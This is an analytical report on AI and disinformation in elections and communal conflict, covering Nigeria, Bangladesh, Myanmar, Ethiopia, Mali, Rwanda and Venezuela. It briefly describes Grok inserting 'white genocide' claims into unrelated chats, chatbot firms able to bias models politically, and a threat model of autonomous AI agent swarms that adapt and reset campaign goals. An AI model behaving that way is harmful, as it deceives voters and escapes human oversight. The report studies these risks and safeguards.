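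In March 2024, members of the Sudanese public used AI to make a fake recording of Hemedti, commander of the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces, plotting with civilian politicians. Mohamed reports that people later shared it as authentic even though its AI origin was public, and that national television helped to spread it. But broadcasters can also stop a false story by checking it or refusing to repeat it. Nobody seems to have measured how often African radio stations spread false stories or stop them, so it is hard to say how much low internet use protects people from them.

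Fake accounts can mislead the same influential people. A journalist or diplomat who uses X to judge the public mood could mistake a few thousand automated posts for national opinion. Schroeder and colleagues see no clear evidence that fully autonomous "swarms" of AI accounts are running large-scale influence operations. They expect mixed teams to come first, with local people supplying knowledge and credibility while AI produces and translates the posts.

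### Nigeria prepares to vote

Nigeria holds a general election in early 2027, in which President Bola Tinubu faces former vice-president Atiku Abubakar and opposition politician Peter Obi. In August 2026, the head of the electoral commission, Joash Amupitan, warned that AI had made fake video, audio and images cheaper and harder to detect (Premium Times, *AI-driven disinformation major threat to 2027 general election*, 2026). In November, the commission announced an AI division within its technology department to look for such material (allAfrica, *Nigeria*, 2026).

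AI disinformation is already circulating ahead of Nigeria's election. In allAfrica's *Nigeria's Upcoming Election Marred by Rising AI Disinformation* (2026), a fact-checker reports seeing parties use AI to make their crowds look larger. The article also describes a lawmaker who made inflammatory remarks at a rally and then said the clips were manipulated. Akintunde Babatunde, who runs a Nigerian centre for journalism, considers this kind of doubt about real footage a deeper danger than the fakes themselves.

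The commission's preliminary voter register reportedly contains duplicate names, people who have died and photographs that look AI-made. A false entry affects the count only if someone votes with it. Nigeria checks voters' fingerprints and faces at polling stations, which should stop most attempts, but poor mobile signals delayed these checks in 2023. If officials let people vote without the checks, false entries could add votes without persuading anyone. The commission says it is investigating. Until it publishes its findings, nobody outside can tell whether the photographs are evidence of fraud, careless registration or harmless editing.

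A unit inside the electoral commission may be good at spotting fake videos of candidates, but it is less suited to judging the commission's own voter register. Voters who already distrust the commission may also doubt the unit's findings about videos. Independent fact-checkers would be more credible on both, provided they can see the registration records.

### Does it matter who controls the AI?

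Concentrated control of AI explains little of what happened in Bangladesh. Supporters of both main parties made AI videos. One administrator told Islam and Abrar that they ran three of the pages in the study and made their videos because they wanted an Islamic party in power. The pages earned some money, but the administrator said this wasn't the motive. A few enthusiasts with cheap tools can make such videos anywhere, without approval from a laboratory or ministry. Schroeder and colleagues also cite experiments in which small open-weight models on ordinary computers made it faster and cheaper to produce political posts for invented people, although nobody has tested such models in a real campaign.

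A government's main advantages are money and distribution. Schroeder and colleagues mention a study by Wack and colleagues (2025) in which a state-backed propaganda campaign published more articles after adopting AI, with no loss of credibility detected in a survey experiment. The increase may have had other causes, and more articles don't necessarily mean more readers or votes. But the finding suggests that a state can expand its propaganda without making it less believable. A private group could use the same AI, but would struggle to pay for years of publishing or get its stories onto national radio. Organised, state-led influence of this kind already exists in Ethiopia, according to Schroeder and colleagues, whereas Mali has many competing groups.

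Social media companies set their platforms' rules, including whether to label AI videos. In Bangladesh, a label on a Facebook video appeared in the main app but not on a computer or in Facebook Lite, a simpler version. Neither the election commission nor voters could change that. The lack of labels affected videos for both parties, so it probably made the debate worse without clearly helping either.

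The companies behind the leading chatbots have the most concentrated control. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that these companies could tilt an election by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if every party has equal access to the models. A partial precedent came in May 2025, when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Users noticed quickly because the claims were so out of place.

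Subtler bias would take longer to find, but outsiders can look for it by asking a chatbot the same political questions every week and comparing the answers. They can't test Myanmar's police database in a similar way. The Grok case and the stealth experiment suggest that a chatbot company would struggle to persuade many people without being detected. That could change if far more people begin to ask chatbots how to vote.

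Control over broadcasting is probably the greater danger where independent media are weak. In Bangladesh, rival parties could answer each other and fact-checkers could publish corrections. A government that controls the radio stations and can jail fact-checkers can repeat a fake without contradiction and dismiss a genuine recording of its own misconduct as AI-generated. Its opponents may have the same AI tools, but only the government can make sure that most voters hear its message. Researchers could test this by finding a false story that state radio broadcast in some districts but not others, then comparing what people in the two groups of districts believed and how they voted.

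## Does AI make conflict between communities worse?

During Bangladesh's election campaign, manipulated online stories often made people fear mob attacks. AI could contribute to violence between communities because ranking posts by engagement may spread hostile posts further than calm ones, and because people can use generative AI to fabricate an atrocity, a threat or a crowd of supporters.

Platforms were using AI to rank posts long before convincing AI-made video was widely available. Facebook was already ranking posts during the violence in Myanmar in 2017 and in Ethiopia from 2020 to 2022, so the best-known cases of AI and communal violence did not involve deepfakes.

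### From a post to an attack

For engagement ranking to cause an attack, several things have to happen:

1. Someone posts a hostile claim about a group or a person.
2. Users react, and the ranking system shows the post to people who would otherwise have missed it.
3. Some of these people become angrier or more frightened, or learn where to find a target.
4. A few of them take part in an attack that they would otherwise have stayed out of.
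5. Nobody stops them.

The weakest step in the argument that AI worsens conflict is the one from hostility to attack. Very few of the many people who read hateful posts attack anyone. Those who do usually have weapons, leaders and some reason to think they won't be punished, and they may have hated their victims for years.

A generated fake works in much the same way, except that the event it shows may never have happened. People who see a fake video of a massacre in the next valley may attack first because they think they are next. Hundreds of invented supporters may embolden someone who would not have acted alone. But it is often doubtful that AI was needed, because a genuine photograph from another war can have the same effect with a new caption.

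AI may worsen conflict most through audio. In *Africa's dominant news source is underprepared for AI disinformation*, Ohamadike (2026) points out that listeners often send clips to community radio stations through WhatsApp, and that producers sometimes broadcast them unchecked during call-in programmes. A fake clip of a local elder calling for revenge, made with a cloned voice, could reach a station's listeners if just one producer believed it was real.

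### Facebook and the Rohingya

In August 2017, Myanmar's army began what it called "clearance operations" against the Rohingya in northern Rakhine State, after a Rohingya insurgent group attacked police and army posts. Soldiers executed men and boys, raped women and burned villages, and more than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. On 19 November 2026, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which settles disputes between states, ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide.

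The army had also been running a campaign on Facebook. According to Solomon's *The ICJ Has Ruled on Myanmar's Genocide. What About Facebook?* (2026), the court examined a network of 43 pages that the military ran or had links to. Between July and December 2017, 36 of them published more than 10,000 pieces of hate speech, which called the Rohingya "animals" and a threat to Buddhism. The commander-in-chief's office had about 2.9 million followers. The Gambia, which brought the case, relied on an analysis by UN investigators to argue that the military had spread this material deliberately (Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case*). Its lawyers also described a Facebook video from August 2017 in which, they said, a soldier clearly encouraged genocidal violence (UN News, *Myanmar's Rohingya people called 'Muslim dogs' before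 attacks, ICJ hears*, 2026).

The judges treated the campaign as circumstantial evidence that the army intended genocide. They found that the hate speech and a history of discriminatory laws had "created an atmosphere that was conducive to the violence". But they voted 14 to one to reject the claim that the posts amounted to direct and public incitement to genocide. The posts encouraged hatred and violence, but the judges were not satisfied that the people who wrote them meant to destroy the Rohingya or had directly called for genocide. The ruling does not show how many people the posts moved to act.

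Facebook's own conduct was outside the court's jurisdiction, but others have examined it. Amnesty International found that the company had ignored repeated warnings and that its algorithms had actively amplified hatred of the Rohingya. A report that Facebook commissioned concluded that the company had not done enough, according to MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Lawsuit Against Meta Over Rohingya Genocide*.

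There is good evidence that the army posted hate speech and that Facebook carried it to a large audience. It is less clear how much Facebook's ranking added to that audience, since a page with 2.9 million followers would have reached many people anyway. The evidence that hostility stirred up on Facebook led to attacks is weaker still. Most of the killers were soldiers under orders, so Facebook would have had little influence on whom they attacked. The army had already driven about 200,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh in 1978 and about 250,000 in 1991 and 1992, before Facebook existed. Facebook more plausibly affected civilians, including whether Buddhist neighbours joined the attacks and whether anyone in Myanmar objected.

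Two small groups controlled the posts. Military commanders decided what the pages published, and a company in California decided how to rank the posts and whether to remove them. If the company had changed the ranking, the commanders would still have had their soldiers and followers. Removing the pages might have done more, because the army would have lost its audience.

American courts have not examined any of this. In 2021, a Rohingya refugee sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, and a second woman later joined her. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the plaintiffs allege that Meta arranged for phones to come with Facebook already installed and adjusted its algorithms to boost negative content. In *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case under Section 230, a US law that protects online companies from claims that treat them as the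 publisher of what their users post. In June, the two women were asking the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Meta was opposing the request (Curley, 2026, *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*).

According to New Mandala's *Online hate endangers the Rohingya as ICJ rules* (2026), hate speech and intimidation against Rohingya refugees are surging in the South-East Asian countries where they now live, while social media companies have cut back on moderation. This puts the refugees in danger, but nothing on the scale of the 2017 violence has followed, which fits the view that mass violence needs an armed organisation as well as a hostile public.

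### A killing in Ethiopia

The war in Tigray, a region in northern Ethiopia, lasted from November 2020 to November 2022. The federal government and its allies fought the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), the party that ran the region. According to experts cited by the Oversight Board, a body that Meta funds to review its decisions, Ethiopian media hardly covered the areas where the fighting took place, so people turned to Facebook for news.

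Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan, taught chemistry at Bahir Dar University in the neighbouring Amhara region. In October 2021, a Facebook post identified him as Tigrayan and accused him of links with the TPLF. Goldberg (2026) reports in *Facebook Posts ‘Led To My Dad’s Murder’* that Meareg's university department and home address also appeared online. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, describes users calling him a "snake". Some complained that the posts would only warn him, and urged others to act quickly. Three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed him home from the university and shot him dead.

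The link between the posts and the violence is much more direct here than in Myanmar. The posts named a man and gave his address, commenters called for action, and killers came to his house. But nobody has shown publicly that the killers saw the posts, or that ranking led them to the posts. If investigators knew who the killers were, the company's records could show whether they saw the posts and whether they found them through a recommendation. The records would not show whether the attack depended on Facebook, since people who knew that a Tigrayan professor lived nearby might have attacked him without it.

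Gathimba argues that Facebook had a commercial reason to leave such posts up. The company preferred "soft actions" to removal because removing posts could lower an engagement measure called Meaningful Social Interactions. Facebook introduced this measure in 2018, after the killings in Rakhine, so the two cases involve different versions of its ranking. Nearly a year before the war, the UN's expert on freedom of expression asked social media companies to set up ways for Ethiopian civil society groups to report dangerous content quickly. One local partner that reported such content said Facebook staff replied that they were not "arbiters of truth".

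The professor's son, Abrham Meareg, sued Meta in Kenya in December 2022. His co-plaintiffs were Fisseha Tekle, a legal adviser at Amnesty International, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan group. Posts had falsely accused Tekle of being a TPLF agent, and he says he cannot safely return to Ethiopia. The plaintiffs allege that Facebook's recommendation systems amplified violent posts (The Star's *Meta can be sued in Kenya over posts related to Ethiopia violence* (2025)), and they want a $2.4 billion fund for victims (allAfrica's *Kenya*). Amnesty has welcomed the case's progress, but it is not a neutral observer because it employs one of the plaintiffs.

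In April 2025, Kenya's High Court ruled that it could hear the case because Facebook had been operating a content review centre in Nairobi when the plaintiffs sued. The next hearing, on 12 November 2026, was about whether the plaintiffs could add new evidence. No court in these cases has yet decided whether ranking contributed to a killing. The question has become urgent again because the truce that ended the war has collapsed.

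### Does a more hostile feed make people more hostile?

An experiment can isolate the effects of feed ranking. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) ran one without a platform's cooperation. In the summer of 2024, they recruited 1,256 American users of X who supported one of the two main parties and gave them a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds.

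A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as animosity towards the other party and support for political violence. The researchers treated a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. After three days of normal use, the extension spent a week either moving hostile posts down the feed or adding more of them, while control groups kept their usual feeds. Participants then rated how warmly they felt towards supporters of the other party, from 0 to 100.

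| Change to the feed | Change in warmth (degrees) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts moved down, so that people saw about 91% fewer | +2.1 | 0.2 to 4.1 |
| About 11 hostile posts a day added | −2.5 | −4.8 to −0.2 |

The researchers calculated that either change equals about three years of the long-term rise in partisan animosity in the United States. People who saw more hostile posts also reported feeling about five points angrier while scrolling, on a scale of 0 to 100, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey. Three-quarters of participants had not noticed that the extension affected their experience.

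Ranking can therefore change how people feel about a rival group, at least slightly and for a short time. Piccardi and colleagues did not measure violence, and a two-degree change in warmth does not show that ranking causes it. Earlier results were mixed. In large experiments during the 2020 US election, for example, showing Facebook and Instagram posts in chronological order instead of ranking them had no detectable effect on polarisation.

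In the experiment, hostile posts got no more reactions than moderate political posts, although political posts as a whole got more than other posts. This casts some doubt on the usual explanation of how ranking does harm, because a system that ranked posts only by these users' reactions would show them more political posts, but not necessarily more hostile ones. Communities at war may well react differently. People who have just lost relatives might respond far more to a hostile post, or they might already be so hostile that another one makes no difference.

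### What one radio station did in Rwanda

The best evidence that a mass medium can increase killing comes from the 1994 Rwandan genocide, which did not involve AI. Extremists from the Hutu majority took over the government and organised the murder of at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. RTLM, the country's most popular radio station, called for the extermination of the Tutsi and referred to them as cockroaches.

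In Rwanda, violence was worst in many places for reasons unrelated to radio, so comparing listeners with non-listeners would prove little. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) instead used the country's hills, which block radio signals in some villages but not in otherwise similar ones. He calculated how much of each village could receive RTLM, a station that called for genocide, and compared this with the number of residents later prosecuted for violence. A one-standard-deviation increase in coverage was associated with about 12–13% more residents prosecuted. Another station, which did not call for genocide, had no such effect, so the effect apparently came from RTLM's content.

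The study separates people who took part in organised violence, mainly with militias, from those who acted less formally. The figure for the second group is the total minus the study's estimate for militias.

| Type of violence | People prosecuted | Attributed to RTLM | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Militia | 77,000 | 22,000 | 29% |
| Individual | 432,000 | 29,000 | 7% |
| Total | 509,000 | 51,000 | 10% |

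About 16,000 of the 22,000 extra militia participants joined because neighbouring villages, rather than their own, received the broadcasts. This fits interviews with perpetrators, which suggest that the broadcasts persuaded a limited number of local leaders, who then recruited others face to face. Low internet use may therefore protect people less from online incitement than from election propaganda, because a militia leader with a phone can still recruit in a neighbouring village that has none.

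These numbers are less exact than they look, because the study measures where people could receive RTLM, not who listened, and the authorities prosecuted more thoroughly in some villages than in others. But the study gives a credible estimate of how much violence would have happened without the broadcasts, which the Facebook cases lack. About 90% would have happened anyway, although the station was popular and called for murder day after day, while the other 10% still involved 51,000 people.

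RTLM is also a clear case of concentrated control. Members of the extremist movement had founded it, and after their coup it became the voice of the new government. Rwanda had dozens of independent newspapers, but few people in the countryside read them. More importantly, RTLM could credibly tell its listeners that the government would not punish them for killing Tutsi or taking their property, which an anonymous account can't do, however many followers it has.

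### Mali, where every side uses AI

In Mali, no single group controls the propaganda. The military government and its Russian ally, Africa Corps, are fighting JNIM, a jihadist group affiliated with al-Qaeda, and the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a mostly Tuareg movement that wants independence for the north. JNIM and the FLA joined forces in 2025. In April 2026, their attacks killed the defence minister and drove the army and the Russians out of the northern town of Kidal.

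All of them have supporters who use generative AI, according to *Algorithms at War*, a September 2026 report by the Timbuktu Institute, a research centre in Dakar. Sud Quotidien's *In Mali, generative AI joins the information war* summarises its findings:

| Side | What it makes with AI | Sophistication or audience |
|---|---|---|
| JNIM | Posters advertising videos of its attacks | Still experimental |
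| FLA supporters | Invented people, such as a Tuareg fighter called Azzghim | An account devoted to Azzghim has 207,000 followers |
| Government supporters | Videos of army victories | One account has over 436,000 followers, and one of its videos had 4.7 million views |
| Africa Corps | Articles, images and comments, spread partly through fake news sites | The most sophisticated of the four |

Azzghim has an advantage over real fighters because nobody can capture or interrogate him. JNIM's main opportunity may be translation. Bakary Sambe, who directs the Timbuktu Institute, told Radio France Internationale that AI could help the group recruit in about 15 languages, with dubbed voices for people who can't read (allAfrica's *Mali* (2026)). The group could send messages about pastoral pride to young Fulani, many of whose families herd cattle, and offer social dignity to poor young people in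 the cities. This is a forecast, and the institute has found only a few posters from JNIM.

The institute describes the government's use of AI as systematic and professional. But the pro-government account with the most striking figures belongs to an individual in Bamako, the capital, so it may be better evidence about the government's supporters than about the government. The 4.7 million views don't show how many viewers were in Mali or what they did afterwards.

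Most of these examples also glorify fighters or attack foreign powers. They don't call on one community to attack another, so they are better evidence of AI in war propaganda than of AI causing communal violence. Sambe says that AI amplifies existing divisions but doesn't create new ones.

### Ethiopia's organised influence

In Ethiopia, the state is the main organiser of online campaigns. Schroeder and colleagues describe how the government and its supporters used Twitter during the Tigray war to portray the TPLF as a threat to the country's existence and Western criticism as neo-colonial. The government has since built a "media army", with paid activists and influencers who repeat coordinated messages, and it encourages Ethiopians abroad to join in. It has also adopted the language of fact-checking in its communications.

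The wartime campaign relied on people. AI-generated images, videos, voices and music came later. They promote Ethiopia's ambition to gain access to the Red Sea, and former officials and pro-government accounts have shared some of them. AI could let the same organisation produce more versions of a message and translate them into Amharic, Oromo, Tigrinya and other languages. But AI models still perform unevenly in African languages, so human writers remain important. Automated moderation is less reliable for the same reason, and may miss a threat that any local reader would recognise.

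Both countries are still some way from automated propaganda wars. Schroeder and colleagues, who see no clear evidence of autonomous "AI swarms" operating at scale, define a swarm as a group of AI agents that keep their own identities, coordinate, and adapt to how people respond. They distinguish four levels of automation:

1. People use AI to write, translate or vary their messages.
2. People direct a set of invented accounts, each with its own identity.
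3. AI agents adjust messages and targets by themselves in response to reactions.
4. The agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals.

Most of the known material from Mali and Ethiopia belongs at the first level. The network of TikTok accounts promoting Azzghim and similar characters may reach the second. Campaigns run by people explain everything reported so far, but a real swarm would probably be hard to recognise from outside, so the lack of evidence of one is only moderately reassuring.

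### One controller or many?

Mali and Ethiopia don't show whether conflict gets worse under one dominant controller of AI or under several competing ones, and nobody has measured AI's effect on violence in either country. Ethiopia's Tigray war was far deadlier than the war in Mali, but large armies fought it, and most of its propaganda came before generative AI. Schroeder and colleagues chose Mali because AI manipulation was especially likely to do harm there, not because it was a typical country.

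Evidence from older media suggests that a dominant controller poses the greater danger of mass killing. In Rwanda and Myanmar, the people behind the propaganda also commanded soldiers or militias and could protect those forces from punishment. Their opponents had little chance of replying to the same audience. Ethiopia's government similarly combines armed force with organised influence, which makes it more worrying than its modest use of AI would suggest.

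Competing propagandists create a different problem. If every side fakes victories and atrocities, people may stop believing real warnings, and a ceasefire becomes harder to keep because any of several groups can invent a violation. No single group can end the problem by deciding to stop its own fakes. Sudan may eventually offer more evidence, as Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that an armed group there has made widespread use of generative AI, one of the first documented cases in any war. But people may also learn to ignore the other side's material. In most of the Sudanese replies that Mohamed examined, for example, people rejected a fake recording of the army chief.

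On present evidence, control over armed men and punishment matters more than control over AI. A group that controls all three is the most dangerous, but most of that danger would remain if it lost AI.

### Land, weapons and older grievances

Algorithms did not create the causes of Mali's conflicts. In central Mali, farmers and herders compete for land and water, and armed groups have recruited on both sides. In March 2019, gunmen killed about 160 people in the Fulani village of Ogossagou, years before people could make convincing fake videos on a phone. In Ethiopia, Amhara and Tigrayan leaders both claim the fertile land of western Tigray. In Rwanda, some killers in the 1994 genocide wanted their neighbours' property.

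JNIM also attracts support by doing some of a state's work. An interview in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism, describes it as the only group able to enforce local judgments. When it caught highway robbers near Timbuktu, it let them leave town for six months, whereas the regional branch of Islamic State cuts off robbers' hands and feet in public. People who accept JNIM's courts because they have no others are responding to more than propaganda.

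Weapons have changed the war in Mali more visibly than propaganda has. Reuters' *African insurgents take to skies with Ukraine-inspired drone tactics* (2026) reports that insurgents in Africa have taken up drone tactics inspired by the war in Ukraine. According to ACLED's *Is the Malian military losing against JNIM?* (2026), Mali's army is losing more and more helicopters and other aircraft, and does not control the land or the main routes around one of its northern bases. Small Wars Journal suggests that JNIM may already be using AI to improve its drone strikes. If so, AI may be contributing to the violence in Mali more through weapons than through content on TikTok.

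However, these causes depend on one another, so it would be wrong to assign each a fixed share of the blame. A land dispute gives people a reason to fight and weapons give them the means, but a false report can determine when the fighting starts and whose house the attackers go to first. In Bahir Dar, the war had already made Tigrayans suspects, and the Facebook posts added one man's name and where to find him.

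## What limits the harm when institutions are weak?

Only Facebook could take down the posts that gave Meareg Amare's address, so his safety depended on the company. Many safeguards against harmful AI also work only if whoever controls the system chooses to apply them. They may be enough when the harm comes from carelessness, but not when a ruling party controls the system and wants its opponents off the voter roll.

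It therefore matters who has to act for a safeguard to work. That may be a domestic body such as a court or election commission, the company that supplies the system, a foreign government, or citizens.

### Notice, audits and appeals

Domestic bodies can do the most good because they can correct a decision before it takes effect. If an agency publishes its criteria, outsiders can test them on real names before officials apply them. Voters who are notified of what the software found can dispute it on appeal, and auditors can look for faults that affect thousands of people at once.

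West Bengal had notices and appeals, and the Supreme Court ordered the Election Commission to publish the names of flagged voters. Publication helped outsiders measure the harm but did little to prevent it. Very few of the voters whom judges removed from the rolls won an appeal in time to vote.

Nigeria could still avoid the same mistake. It elects a president on 16 January 2027, and its electoral commission, INEC, already uses AI to find duplicate faces and fingerprints on a register of more than 100 million voters, according to allAfrica. In October 2026, the civic group Yiaga Africa held a forum in Abuja with INEC, technology companies and other partners. Its communiqué, reported by allAfrica (2026), recommended that:

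- INEC publish a framework setting out each use of AI, its risks, its data sources and what the vendors are responsible for.
- INEC also publish the steps by which it turns Form EC8A, the paper result sheet from each polling unit, into a final result, including how it resolves discrepancies.
- Independent auditors test the technology before the election and check the vendors' claims.
- A person investigate every alert about a duplicate voter or an odd result, with no automatic deletion, rejection or suspension.

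The last proposal, to keep flagged voters on the roll until somebody decides their case, would probably protect voters most, because they could still vote if the work ran late. Suppose the software flagged 1% of the register, or a million people. Nigeria has 774 local government areas, so each would have about 1,300 cases. If one officer in each area spent 20 minutes on every case, the work would take about 54 working days, but by early December only about 30 remained. Some real duplicates would stay on the roll too, but the fingerprint and face checks at polling stations should stop most people from voting twice.

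The rule also matters for election results. INEC's chairman, Joash Amupitan, said that algorithms could pick out unusual patterns and poor images before a polling unit's result enters the system. But a village may vote almost unanimously for a candidate because he comes from there. If the software rejected such results automatically, it could cancel thousands of valid votes.

INEC has accepted some of this. It committed to finishing the framework and adopting a binding rule on human oversight, allAfrica reports. EconoTimes' *Nigeria's INEC Sets Human Checks for Election AI Ahead of 2027 Vote* (2026) adds that a policy in force since September 2025 already requires testing and human verification. INEC must also approve a report on a tool's pilot before using the tool nationwide.

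However, this means INEC approves its own pilots. The forum's proposals have not yet been tested in a general election, and an outside audit six weeks before the vote would leave little time to fix any problems the auditors found. Human checks can also become a formality, as they did when officers in West Bengal signed thousands of notices a day. Publishing the framework would still help, because a party that went to court could point to a specific promise that INEC had broken.

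### What suppliers can refuse

A supplier can forbid certain uses in its contract, refuse individual requests, or stop providing the service. Contract terms are the weakest of these if the supplier can't see what its customer does. Flock Safety, for example, can't detect abuse of its cameras.

When a supplier leaves a country, another can take its place, as happened in Pakistan. Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025) used trade records and leaked company files to trace the country's national firewall, which blocks websites and virtual private networks. Pakistan bought the firewall in much the same way as other governments buy surveillance AI, though it is not an AI system as such. The Canadian company Sandvine supplied the first version in 2018 and pulled out in 2023. That same year, the Chinese company Geedge Networks supplied a more advanced replacement, apparently reusing some of the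 equipment Sandvine had installed.

One company's departure therefore did not free Pakistanis from censorship. But the new firewall also used components from Niagara Networks in the United States and Thales in France. If these companies had refused as well, Geedge would have had to find other parts, which might have delayed the project or made it more expensive.

AI laboratories face the same problem of substitutes. When ChatGPT refused to help Chinese operators plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, they went ahead without it. They achieved very little, though. None of the YouTube videos OpenAI identified had more than four views, and the operators reported that platforms removed almost 200 of their accounts in the first few days. The removals may have limited the campaign more than ChatGPT's refusal did, although such a clumsy effort might have failed anyway.

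It is even harder to know what a ban prevents. One user whom OpenAI linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, asked ChatGPT to edit a proposal for an election interference team, apparently in Africa. The user's most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI banned the accounts and found no activity on the ground that matched the plans. The ban may have stopped the plans, or Rybar may never have found a client.

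Governments can also retaliate against a company that enforces its rules. Schroeder and colleagues recount that during Uganda's 2021 election, Facebook suspended government-linked accounts that were secretly working together, and the government then blocked Facebook. The company had removed some propaganda, but ordinary Ugandans lost a place to discuss the election.

Microsoft has promised to load the final list of candidates from Nigeria's electoral commission, INEC, into its systems to help restrict misleading AI images of them. The measure doesn't depend on Nigerian courts, but it covers only Microsoft's tools. It also might not protect a politician whom the commission had kept off the ballot.

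### Export controls and sanctions

Foreign governments can pressure suppliers that don't want to restrain themselves. The United States keeps an Entity List of organisations that generally can't receive certain American goods and technology without a licence. It added Sandvine in February 2024 because governments had used the company's products for mass web monitoring and censorship. According to the US Bureau of Industry and Security, Sandvine then changed its leadership and business model. By the time the United States took it off the list, the company had left 32 non-democratic countries and was leaving 24 more.

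That is a large change in one company's behaviour, but the bureau did not say how many of these governments found another supplier. Pakistan had found one before the listing. American controls also have less effect on sales by Chinese companies, which made more surveillance AI export deals than American companies in the data collected by Beraja and colleagues. Controls on components might reach further, judging by the parts in Pakistan's new firewall.

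Controls on AI models can hurt the wrong people. In June 2026, the US government told Anthropic, apparently for cyber security reasons, that it needed licences to provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the company couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. A similar order aimed at repressive governments could cut off the journalists who investigate them, while police who had already downloaded an open-weight model could still use it.

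Sanctions can punish a supplier or official directly, for instance by freezing their assets. Mizzima's *HRM submission to UN says Myanmar junta building 'digital dictatorship'* reports that Human Rights Myanmar has asked UN member states to suspend transfers of surveillance technology to Myanmar and to sanction the suppliers. Sanctions might make the army's Chinese face-recognition cameras harder to repair. They would probably have less effect on the checkpoints, where officials seem mainly to look people up in a database.

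### Counting the votes independently in Venezuela

In 2024, Venezuela's opposition showed how much citizens can do when official bodies are against them. Allies of President Nicolás Maduro controlled the electoral council, which announced that he had won the 28 July election with just over 51% of the vote. The council never published results for individual polling stations.

The opposition had prepared to document the vote count itself. Each of about 30,000 voting machines printed a tally sheet when the polls closed, and party witnesses had the right to a copy. Volunteers collected these copies, scanned them and put them online. The sheets covered about 83.5% of the machines and showed the opposition candidate, Edmundo González, with 67% of the vote to Maduro's 30%.

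The missing sheets could not have changed the winner. If the missing machines took about as many votes each as the others, González's 37-point lead on 83.5% of the votes equals about 31 points of all votes cast (0.835 × 37). Even if Maduro had won every vote in the other 16.5%, González would have won by about 14 points. Anyone could check this without trusting the opposition's arithmetic, because the sheets were public and carried codes that made them hard to forge. The Carter Center, an American organisation with observers in the country, concluded that the election could not be considered democratic.

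But the evidence did not put González in office. The authorities arrested more than 2,000 people in the unrest that followed, and González fled to Spain. Maduro began a new term in January 2025 and held power until American forces captured him a year later. The tally sheets showed that the official result was false and gave other governments good reason to reject it, but the opposition could not use them to make soldiers or judges enforce the actual result.

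The method also needs a paper record that witnesses can obtain. In Myanmar, where neither voters nor candidates could check the machines' count, volunteers would have had little to collect. Nigeria does have paper sheets, but volunteers would have to cover 176,846 polling units, about six times the number of machines in Venezuela.

Observers can manage with far fewer by taking a random sample. The margin of error for a candidate's share is then roughly

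1.96 × *s* ÷ √*n*

where *n* is the number of polling units in the sample and *s* is the standard deviation of the candidate's share across units. If *s* is 30 percentage points, a sample of 1,500 units gives a margin of about 1.5 points. That is enough to expose a large national fraud, although it can't show which polling units were responsible. It also assumes that units have similar numbers of voters and that observers reach all the chosen ones, including those in remote or dangerous areas. AI could speed up the reading of handwritten sheets, but people still have to be there to collect them.

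### Fact-checkers and editors

Fact-checking also depends on people outside the government, and it can be simple. OpenAI describes a Russian-linked operation that placed articles on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. A search of the university's library found no record of him. The operation's largest known Facebook page had only about 3,000 followers, so the news sites probably gave it most of its credibility. An editor could have kept the articles out by looking up the author.

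Journalists who are in danger may avoid the claims that most need checking. Schroeder and colleagues cite research from Ethiopia and Mali in which fact-checkers avoided sensitive political claims because they were under pressure and had poor access to reliable sources. In one survey of Malian journalists and media workers, about 68% worried about censorship or censored themselves.

Readers can do some of the checking themselves. In Kenya and Nigeria, prompting people to think about accuracy made them less willing to share false claims about COVID-19. The experiment measured only whether people said they would share the claims, and people may find it easier to doubt a medical rumour than a story that makes their own side look good.

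### Arrests over alleged deepfakes

Laws against deepfakes depend on police and prosecutors to enforce them, and voters may need protection from those same officials. Badgi (2026), in *Deepfakes Are Dominating Global Elections, and Regulation Is Playing Catch-Up*, notes that governments struggle to tell political expression from deception and to act before misleading content reaches voters. A government under no outside scrutiny also has a strong incentive to classify content in whatever way favours it.

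Two recent arrests in India show the danger. In July 2026, police in Odisha arrested a 19-year-old for posting obscene, digitally altered images and videos of the chief minister and other dignitaries. Officers had found the posts during "routine social media patrolling", according to IANS's *Odisha* (2026). Nothing in the police's account suggests that the posts deceived anyone, though they may have been crude and insulting.

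The second case is more troubling. In October, Delhi police arrested a man for allegedly circulating an AI-made video of someone in police uniform misbehaving with a woman during a protest against the Election Commission, webindia123's *Delhi* (2026) reports. A fake video could have provoked violence against officers, but if the video was real, the arrest punished a man for exposing misconduct. The police should not decide whether it was real, because it accused one of their own.

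Other arrests look easier to defend. In June, Nigerian police reportedly arrested a man over a viral audio clip that imitated President Bola Tinubu's voice. According to the headline of P.M. News' *Man who fooled thousands with fake Tinubu's voice has been arrested* (2026), he deceived thousands of people, which a parody does not normally do.

The Odisha case shows that police can already arrest opposition politicians without a special deepfake law. They relied on the general criminal code and an information technology law from 2000. These cases don't prove that governments are using deepfake laws to jail opposition politicians, but such a law could make arrests easier to justify unless it covers only deliberate deception, protects satire and leaves the decision to an independent court.

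CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* finds that Singapore's tight regulation protected its elections but risked restricting free expression. In Germany, strong regulation, alongside independent fact-checkers, helped maintain public trust. A country that copied the German rules without independent fact-checkers or courts could end up with something closer to censorship.

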